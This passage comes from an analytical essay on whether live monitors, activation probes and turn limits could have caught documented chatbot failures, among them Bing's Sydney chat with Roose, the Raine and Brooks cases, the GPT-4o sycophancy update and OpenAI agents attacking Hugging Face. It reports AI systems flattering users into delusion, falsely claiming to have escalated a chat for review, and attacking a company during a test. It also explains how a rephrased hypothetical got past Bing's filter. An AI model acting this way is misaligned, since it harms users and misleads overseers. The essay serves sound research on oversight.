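Roose had asked for the monologue and the lists, as a novelist might, but not for a declaration of love, and he tried several times to change the subject afterwards. The reply at turn 44 is therefore a more sensible choice than the one at turn 16. A lead of 28 turns is far longer than any that researchers have measured, but it partly reflects how slowly this conversation developed, and it assumes that the operator would have treated a requested role as a reason to act.

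The end of the transcript gives some evidence about whether the drift had built up. At turn 58, Roose asked which programming languages Bing knew, the kind of technical question that came before the highest projections in the experiments. Bing listed Python, C++ and Java but returned to love in the same reply. At turn 59, Roose asked it to switch back to search mode and help him buy a rake, and its reply was entirely ordinary. Two turns later, Bing declared its love again.

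The question about programming did not restore Bing's usual manner, so the earlier conversation evidently still had a strong effect. The rake question may have worked because Roose named the mode he wanted and because the web search added a lot of unrelated text to the model's input. A monitor that scored each reply separately would probably have rated turn 59 as normal, and an operator who took that as proof of recovery would have been wrong.

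A drift score is less certain to have flagged the other hostile chats. The argument about Avatar began when someone asked where the film was showing, and bounded factual questions like that usually keep a model close to its default character. Von Hagen's chat probably turned hostile because of what Bing had found about him online. The score might still have fallen once the replies became hostile, since hostile replies are unlike an assistant's usual ones. But nobody appears to have tested the Assistant Axis on a chatbot arguing with a user about the date.

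### The filter that was already running

Bing already had a live monitor that read text. Microsoft's classifiers checked searches, messages and replies for harmful content, and a flag could make the system withhold a reply, change the subject or send the user to ordinary search results. Three of Bing's replies to Roose disappeared, at turns 21, 25 and 39, and a stock message replaced each one. McGregor infers that a separate program was monitoring the conversation and deleting replies that broke a safety rule.

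Microsoft's software first deleted a reply 23 turns before the declaration of love, so it had detected trouble early enough to intervene. But each deletion affected only one reply. If Microsoft had ended any chat after two deletions, Roose's would have stopped at turn 25. That rule would not have required activation monitoring or a new detector. Microsoft has not published the filter's false positive rate, so nobody outside the company knows how many harmless chats the rule would also have ended.

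Deleting a reply after the user had started to read it also seems to have made matters worse. At turn 22, Roose asked to see the answer that had just vanished. Bing refused twice, but after he rephrased the question as a hypothetical, it produced much the same list at turn 24, which the filter did not delete. McGregor infers from the transcript that the stock refusal became part of the conversation and made Bing more likely to refuse in its next replies, but that this effect faded as Roose added messages. Microsoft has not described how the system worked, but this explanation fits the order of events.

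A probe might have stopped the list after a line or two, but Roose would still have seen the start of it unless Microsoft had held the text back.

The filter deleted none of the declarations of love. Microsoft's examples of problematic content include violence, self-harm, hateful speech and illegal activity, and a chatbot repeatedly declaring its love to a married man fits none of them. Like a trained probe, the text classifiers were built to detect only the kinds of content someone had listed in advance. A capable language model with a broader instruction, such as to flag any reply that would upset a reasonable user, would very likely have flagged the conversation by turn 52, when the chatbot returned to love just after Roose wrote that the conversation was becoming uncomfortable. It might well have done so at turn 16, where the reply plainly expresses a wish to destroy things.

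Judging by the transcript, the probe would have had only a small advantage in timing. A drift score might have fallen between turns 6 and 15, before the words became alarming, but this is the least supported part of the prediction. From turn 16 onwards, anyone reading the text could see that something was wrong. The probe's main advantage would have been cost, since having GPT-4 reread every live chat would have been expensive for Microsoft.

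### What could Microsoft have done with an alarm?

Several of the responses available to an operator would probably have failed in this conversation, because versions of them did fail. Bing asked to change the subject after the second deletion, but Roose kept going. Roose's own later attempts to change the subject, at turns 50, 52, 56 and 58, didn't stop Bing either. A hidden reminder of Bing's instructions might have worked for a reply or two, as the request for search mode did at turn 59, but the conversation that caused the drift would still have been in the model's input.

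Clearing the conversation would have been more likely to work. If a monitor had fired at turn 16 and the service had started a new chat, the model would no longer have had the monologue to continue. But Roose was a journalist testing limits, and he could have asked about Jung again in his first message. The experiments on other models suggest that one strongly worded message can cause most of the shift, so he might have reached the same monologue within a few turns. The monitor would then have had to fire again each time. A single restart might have been enough for a lonely user who had drifted into such a conversation unintentionally.

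Microsoft could also have routed sensitive questions to a scripted reply, and it seems to have done something similar within days. Users who asked about Bing's feelings, or about Sydney, got a polite refusal to continue. When a Bloomberg reporter asked whether she could call the chatbot Sydney, it told her that the conversation was over, according to Tom's Guide's *Microsoft cracks down on Bing Chat sharing its feelings*. Microsoft has not said whether this came from a classifier, new instructions or further training. The change dealt with the failure that newspapers had just reported, but it also blocked a harmless question about a name.

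### The turn limit as a rival

The five-turn limit, which Microsoft announced three days after Roose's chat, would have ended his session just after he asked to see Bing's rules, ten turns before he mentioned Jung. Roose recalls that Microsoft first tried a limit of 11 replies, which would also have ended the session before he mentioned Jung. The five-turn limit didn't require labelled examples, a detection threshold or a theory of what had gone wrong. Within a session, it prevented every failure that needs more than five turns to develop.

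Microsoft's five-turn limit interrupted every conversation that would have run longer. Suppose 10,000 of every 100,000 chats would have gone past five turns, and ten of those 10,000 would have gone wrong. Microsoft has not published either number. The table compares the limit with a probe that catches 80% of the bad chats and flags 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Five-turn limit | Probe |
|---|---|---|
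| Bad chats interrupted | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Harmless chats interrupted | 9,990 | about 1,000 |
| Share of interruptions that were justified | 0.1% | 0.8% |

Most of the probe's alarms would also have been false, but it would have interrupted a tenth as many harmless chats as the five-turn limit did. It would have spared many of the people using Bing for what Microsoft called "social entertainment", a use that had surprised the company. Each interruption under the limit was mild, since the user only had to click an icon and start a new topic, but a long piece of fiction or a complicated holiday plan lost its history every five turns.

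Microsoft evidently disliked this drawback too. It soon raised the limits to six turns per chat and 60 a day, and said it intended to raise them again. In April it still described the limit as its answer to "conversational drift" and was looking for other approaches. A working drift monitor would have been useful then, because it could have let most long chats continue as Microsoft relaxed the limit.

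A limit on length also does not prevent bad replies with other causes. Fortune (2024) reported that, a year later, Microsoft's Copilot told a user who claimed to have post-traumatic stress disorder that it did not care whether they lived or died. Microsoft blamed users for deliberately tricking the chatbot and strengthened its safety filters.

### How likely was an interruption?

The answer depends on whether we assume Microsoft had the tools of February 2023 or those of 2026. In February 2023, Microsoft would almost certainly not have been running a drift probe, because nobody had published the method and the people in charge did not know they had the problem. The grades below assume that Microsoft had an axis built from Bing's own replies.

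| | Grade | Evidence from Bing | Evidence from other models only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection: the score falls during Roose's chat | Likely | The replies plainly leave Bing's usual manner | That such a change shows along one direction in the activations |
| Timing: it falls before the declaration of love | Likely | The monologue comes 28 turns earlier | That questions about feelings and requests for a role lower the score |
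| Timing: it falls before the monologue | Uncertain | None | That milder questions about feelings lower it enough |
| Action: the alarm stops what followed | Possible, if it clears the chat | Deleting single replies and changing the subject both failed | That a fresh chat removes drift caused by the history |

Of the steps needed to prevent the declaration of love, action gets the weakest grade, and Bing's record is most informative about this step. Microsoft's filter fired three times during the conversation, and Roose could continue each time. A probe that triggered the same response would have added more alarms at about the same point and probably changed very little. If the probe had instead triggered a rule that started a new chat, it could have ended Roose's session at about turn 16 without interrupting most other long conversations.

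## Would it have helped in the failures reported since 2025?

Since Roose's chat with Bing, people have reported much more serious harm from chatbots, and some of those cases are documented well enough to show which step failed. A monitor can miss a problem because its baseline for what counts as normal is wrong. Detecting a problem also doesn't prevent harm if the alarm comes too late or nobody acts on it.

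### The flags in the Raine case

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI that August. They allege in their *First Amended Complaint* that OpenAI's moderation software scored every message and image he sent for self-harm and other dangers. By their count, it flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. The parents allege that OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation despite these flags.

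If that is right, ordinary text moderation had detected the danger months before Adam died, and a probe that sent the same alarm to the same system would not have helped.

A simple rule would have been enough to detect the trend. If a user's flags in five successive weeks number 3, 6, 10, 15 and 20, a cumulative sum with an allowance of 5 a week goes 0, 1, 6, 16, 31, so a limit of 10 triggers an alarm in the fourth week. The only demanding requirement is that the software count flags across separate chats, which means keeping scores linked to an account and creates privacy risks.

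No court has tested these figures. The parents describe the scores as a record made at the time, but they attribute at least one to OpenAI's Moderation API. Outside developers can also use that tool, so some of the scores may come from running the chats through it later. Those scores would show what OpenAI could have detected, but not what it did detect.

The last photograph Adam sent showed preparations for suicide. His parents allege that the tool rated it 0% for self-harm, yet ChatGPT's reply, as they quote it, acknowledged what he intended. A probe might have helped, because activations reflect the earlier conversation and could have revealed an intention that a tool scoring one image by itself would miss. A text classifier could also have caught it by reading the reply, which described the situation plainly.

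### What OpenAI answered

OpenAI denied responsibility in a court filing on 25 November 2025, arguing that a full reading of the chats shows that ChatGPT did not cause the death and that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company also argued that he had broken its terms of service, which forbid asking for advice about self-harm, and that he had told the chatbot his suicidal thoughts began at age 11, as Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the response "disturbing". The chat logs that OpenAI submitted are sealed, so outsiders can't check either side's account against them.

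Both sides could be right about their numbers, since a chatbot can recommend a helpline 100 times while moderation software flags 377 messages. The dispute is then about whether repeatedly recommending help to someone who kept coming back was an adequate response. It was still a response, so it is not quite accurate to say that the software flagged the messages and nothing happened.

OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) on the day the parents filed their suit. It acknowledged that the company's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations because parts of the model's safety training may weaken. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first, then give an answer that violates the safeguards many messages later. OpenAI also wrote that its classifiers sometimes failed to block content because they rated it as less severe than it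 was.

The post also describes what could follow an alarm at the time. When OpenAI detected users planning to hurt other people, it sent their conversations to a small team of reviewers, who could ban accounts and refer imminent threats to the police. For self-harm, it described supportive replies, helpline referrals and automatic blocking of replies that broke the rules, and said it was not referring these cases to the police for privacy reasons. That choice is defensible, but it relied mostly on the model to respond, and the same post cast doubt on the model's reliability.

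Sending every such case to a person would take 5,000 full-time reviewers, assuming ten minutes for each of the estimated 1.2 million users a week who show signs of suicidal planning or intent. An operator could start with the highest scores and the steepest rises, and leave the rest to automatic responses. OpenAI, for example, began routing sensitive chats to a reasoning model that autumn.

OpenAI has since trained its models to make more use of warning signs from earlier in a conversation. In May 2026, it reported that the new training and safety summaries had improved safe responses in long simulated conversations by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of possible harm to others. It again gave no starting rates. The change doesn't involve an activation monitor, so it would help even when a monitor raises no alarm.

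### Could tests have found the weakness?

The Raines also argue that OpenAI tested GPT-4o, the model Adam used, in the wrong way before launch, evaluating it almost entirely on isolated prompts. They infer this from the report that OpenAI published with GPT-5 in August 2025. In that report, GPT-4o had a perfect score for handling requests for self-harm instructions when each test was a single prompt and answer, but scored 73.5% when the tests had several rounds of conversation.

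A developer could have detected a fall from 100% to 73.5%, and learned that the safeguard was unreliable, with a few dozen multi-turn tests. If the true success rate is 73.5%, the chance that ten independent tests all succeed is 0.735^10, or about 5%. The longer tests may have contained harder requests, so we can't attribute the whole drop to length. Finding the weakness would not have been enough to prevent this death. OpenAI would also have had to delay the launch or repair the model, and the repair would have had to keep working over months of use.

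The case is still at an early stage. In January 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered the lawsuit to be coordinated with others that blame ChatGPT for suicides and mental harm. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) gives their number as 12, while Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) gives it as 13. The judge paused them until a trial judge could take over. In August that trial judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, a later round-up of suits against OpenAI, lists the Raine case without any outcome.

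### Three weeks with Allan Brooks

The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) also names a suit by Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner. In 2025 ChatGPT convinced him that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics and that the fate of the world depended on what he did next. *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the exchange took about 300 hours and ran to more than a million words. Brooks had no history of mental illness. His delusion lasted around three weeks, and another chatbot, Google's Gemini, helped him recover from it.

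Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI for four years, got Brooks's permission to study the whole transcript. He ran it through text classifiers that OpenAI had developed with MIT and released publicly. They look for qualities in a chatbot's replies that can reinforce a delusion. More than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks showed "unwavering agreement", and more than 90% affirmed that he was unique, according to Landymore, in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*.

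With percentages that high, an alarm could have fired after little text. For example, a rule might fire when at least eight of ten replies show unwavering agreement. If each reply independently has an 85% chance of showing it, the rule has an 82% chance of firing on any given group of ten, and less than a 1% chance of not firing for three groups in a row.

The figures don't reveal how often the same rule would interrupt other people. For that, someone would have to run the classifiers on ordinary chats, and the result makes an enormous difference:

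| Share of ordinary replies that show unwavering agreement | Chance of a false alarm per ten replies |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.008% |
| 50% | 5.5% |
| 85% | 82% |

A live monitor would be well suited to the case in the first row but a nuisance in the second. In the last row, the classifier wouldn't be measuring anything specific to Brooks. Agreeing with a user is often correct, as when a student has solved an equation properly, so the operator would have to combine the signal with other evidence, such as signs that the user has stopped sleeping or is making ever larger claims. Adler's numbers also cover the entire transcript, and the first few hours may have looked much more normal than the rest.

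Even so, Adler concluded that OpenAI had classifiers that could detect the excessive validation, but he told Nolan that their signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". OpenAI has not said that it was running these classifiers on live chats, but either way, nothing in the product responded to them.

### What would a probe have added?

Live activation monitoring might have added very little to the detection of ChatGPT's flattery, which was visible in the text of nearly every message. A classifier that read only the text found it. This fits the results of Oldfield and colleagues, whose sycophancy monitors performed almost as well when they reread the text instead of using live activations.

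A probe for the wrong property could even have done worse. Brooks's conversation was about mathematics, and technical questions tend to keep a model near the default end of the Assistant Axis. A chatbot that works through formulas in a helpful tone may look like a good assistant on that axis even if every formula is worthless. A sycophancy vector would have suited Brooks's case better.

A probe could have saved substantial compute because it would not have to process any text again. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) tests a text-only monitor that uses a large model, Claude Opus 4.1, to check each new message and the full conversation before it for signs of a one-sided emotional bond with a chatbot. If a million-word conversation consists of 1,000 exchanges of 1,000 words, a monitor that reprocesses everything after each exchange processes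 1,000 words, then 2,000, and so on up to a million, for a total of about 500 million. Reusing earlier computations would reduce this work a great deal, and a classifier that used only the latest exchange would process a million words in all.

A probe for dishonesty would probably have missed one part of the conversation. When Brooks began to suspect the truth, he demanded that ChatGPT report itself. It replied that it was escalating the conversation for review by OpenAI, and later that it had submitted several critical flags. This was convincing enough that Adler asked OpenAI whether ChatGPT had gained such an ability, and OpenAI confirmed that it had not. ChatGPT also couldn't detect whether any automatic flag existed, so its activations may have contained no sign of a known falsehood. A simple rule applied to the text would have worked better. Since ChatGPT can't escalate a conversation,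 any reply in which it claims to have done so is false, and software can replace the claim with a link to a real reporting form.

Brooks reached real people at OpenAI. He wrote to its support team repeatedly, describing the psychological harm and including excerpts, but received largely generic answers, including advice on how to change the name the chatbot used for him. Something similar had happened to the user in India who complained about Bing's chatbot before its launch. A direct report from the person affected is better evidence than any monitoring score. If staff don't recognise an emergency from such a report, a monitor that sends them more alarms is unlikely to help.

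In response to an alarm, Adler suggests prompting users to end long sessions and start new ones, and providing more support staff. Gemini helped Brooks recover, which is weak evidence that a new session could help, since Gemini had not spent three weeks building the theory with him. But Brooks chose to consult Gemini, and a user who still believes in their discovery might paste the theory into the new chat and continue.

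Testing before release could have uncovered the tendency, though not this particular conversation. Testers could have simulated a user with a grand theory, and they would not have needed 300 hours of conversation to see whether the model ever disagreed. An article from McGill University describes how researchers fed Gemini an imaginary user's delusions bit by bit. When the user announced a plan to share a message with the world, Gemini wished them clarity and inspiration and missed the signs of a mental health crisis. A researcher who tested several companies' models told 404 Media that the laboratories probably hadn't anticipated such harms, and that some, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had put real effort into reducing the harms. The researcher added that not every laboratory makes time for this kind of testing, because of the pressure to release new models quickly.

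Outsiders can rarely check how well the companies are doing. Adler could analyse this case only because Brooks gave him the chats. In a post that Santa Clara University quotes, Adler warns that AI companies are more inclined to publish analyses that reflect well on them, which is a reason for caution about OpenAI's figures on its own improvements.

### When the default character changes

In the Raine and Brooks cases, the problem grew within a single user's conversations, whereas OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o changed ChatGPT for everyone. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions.

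A drift monitor compares a model with its own normal behaviour. Suppose the old model's replies have an average flattery score of 2, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The monitor flags replies that score more than three standard deviations above the average, which is 3.5. If the scores follow a bell curve, it flags about 0.13% of replies. The update raises the average to 3 and leaves the standard deviation unchanged. If the developer recalibrates the monitor on the new model, the threshold rises to 4.5 and the monitor still flags about 0.13% of replies, even though they are more flattering on average.

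The same thing would happen with an Assistant Axis built from the updated model, because the model's default character would already be sycophantic. Activation capping would then keep the model close to that character.

Keeping the old threshold of 3.5 would solve the problem in this example, since about 16% of the new model's replies would exceed it, more than 100 times as many as before. In practice, the developer couldn't be sure what such a jump meant, because the update might have damaged the probe, as fine-tuning often did in Duan's tests. To find out, the developer would give both versions the same prompts and compare the replies, which it can do before releasing the update.

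OpenAI had run many tests before the launch. It reported that the automated evaluations generally looked good and that the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who tried the model before launch thought its behaviour was "slightly off", though they were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on a launch tracked sycophancy, even though its staff had discussed the risk for some time and its published rules for the model discouraged the behaviour. OpenAI released the model on the basis of the positive results and later said this was the wrong decision.

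OpenAI had sycophancy on its list of faults but wasn't measuring it at the point where a bad result could stop a launch, so the enumeration problem does not explain this failure.

The measurement would have been cheap, because the change affected ordinary replies. The number of replies that a tester needs to grade from each version, for an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, is roughly

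n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of sycophantic replies before and after the update. If the share doubles from 10% to 20%, n is 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01, or about 196. Compare that with the 300,000 clean tests it takes to rule out a failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations. Testing is at its best when a fault is common, and a monitor that looks for departures from the usual is at its worst.

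User approval was also a poor guide. One change in the update rewarded the model for answers that users had given a thumbs-up, and OpenAI believes this probably favoured more agreeable replies. People tend to like being agreed with, so a probe trained to recognise conversations that users rated badly would have learned the same preference and might have given the flattery a good score.

OpenAI found the problem by monitoring live use, though not by monitoring activations. It began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. Over the following two days, staff reviewed early usage and feedback across all users, and by Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as it should. They changed its system prompt that night to limit the damage and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The recovery was quick, but OpenAI's *Sycophancy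 in GPT‑4o* reports that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so even a few days of bad advice could reach a great many people.

OpenAI responded by adding a check for sycophancy to its pre-launch tests. It also promised to treat personality and behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the only evidence is a tester's impression.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

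The most serious incident of 2026 involved agents and no vulnerable user. From 11 to 13 July, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to OpenAI's August technical report. Whatever monitoring OpenAI had therefore did not lead it to the agents until a week after the attack ended. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, so a text monitor would have had ample material. None of this establishes whether anyone was examining the agents' activations. In October, OpenAI described its activation probes for misconduct by agents, but that doesn't show whether they were running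 in July. The attack happened during a test, so a developer may need a live monitor before release as well as after it.

OpenAI had a better result with another internal model designed to work on its own for very long periods. The company first gave a limited group monitored access and observed unwanted behaviour that its existing evaluations had not captured. It then paused access, wrote new evaluations based on this behaviour, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and restored access with the monitoring still on. OpenAI concludes that limited, monitored deployment needs to accompany testing, because test conditions never perfectly match real use.

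### The four cases side by side

"Detectable" in this table means detectable by any method, since text was enough in at least two of the cases.

| Case | Detectable | Detectable in time | Acted on | Preventable by testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam Raine | Yes, by text moderation, if the allegations are correct | Yes, months before, on the same condition | Disputed: ChatGPT recommended help, but allegedly no system stopped a conversation | Partly: multi-turn tests exposed a weakness in the model |
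| Allan Brooks | Yes, by text classifiers that Adler ran afterwards | Probably, though nobody has published when the pattern began | No: support staff sent mostly generic advice | Probably, with simulated users who hold delusions |
| GPT-4o update | Yes, by comparison with the previous version, but not as drift from the model's own normal | Yes, before launch; in fact OpenAI noticed about three days after the rollout began | Yes: OpenAI restored the previous version | Yes, with a few hundred replies graded for sycophancy |
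| Hugging Face attack | Probably, from the agents' messages | Unknown; OpenAI traced it to its agents a week after it ended | Yes, but only afterwards | Unclear: it happened during a test |
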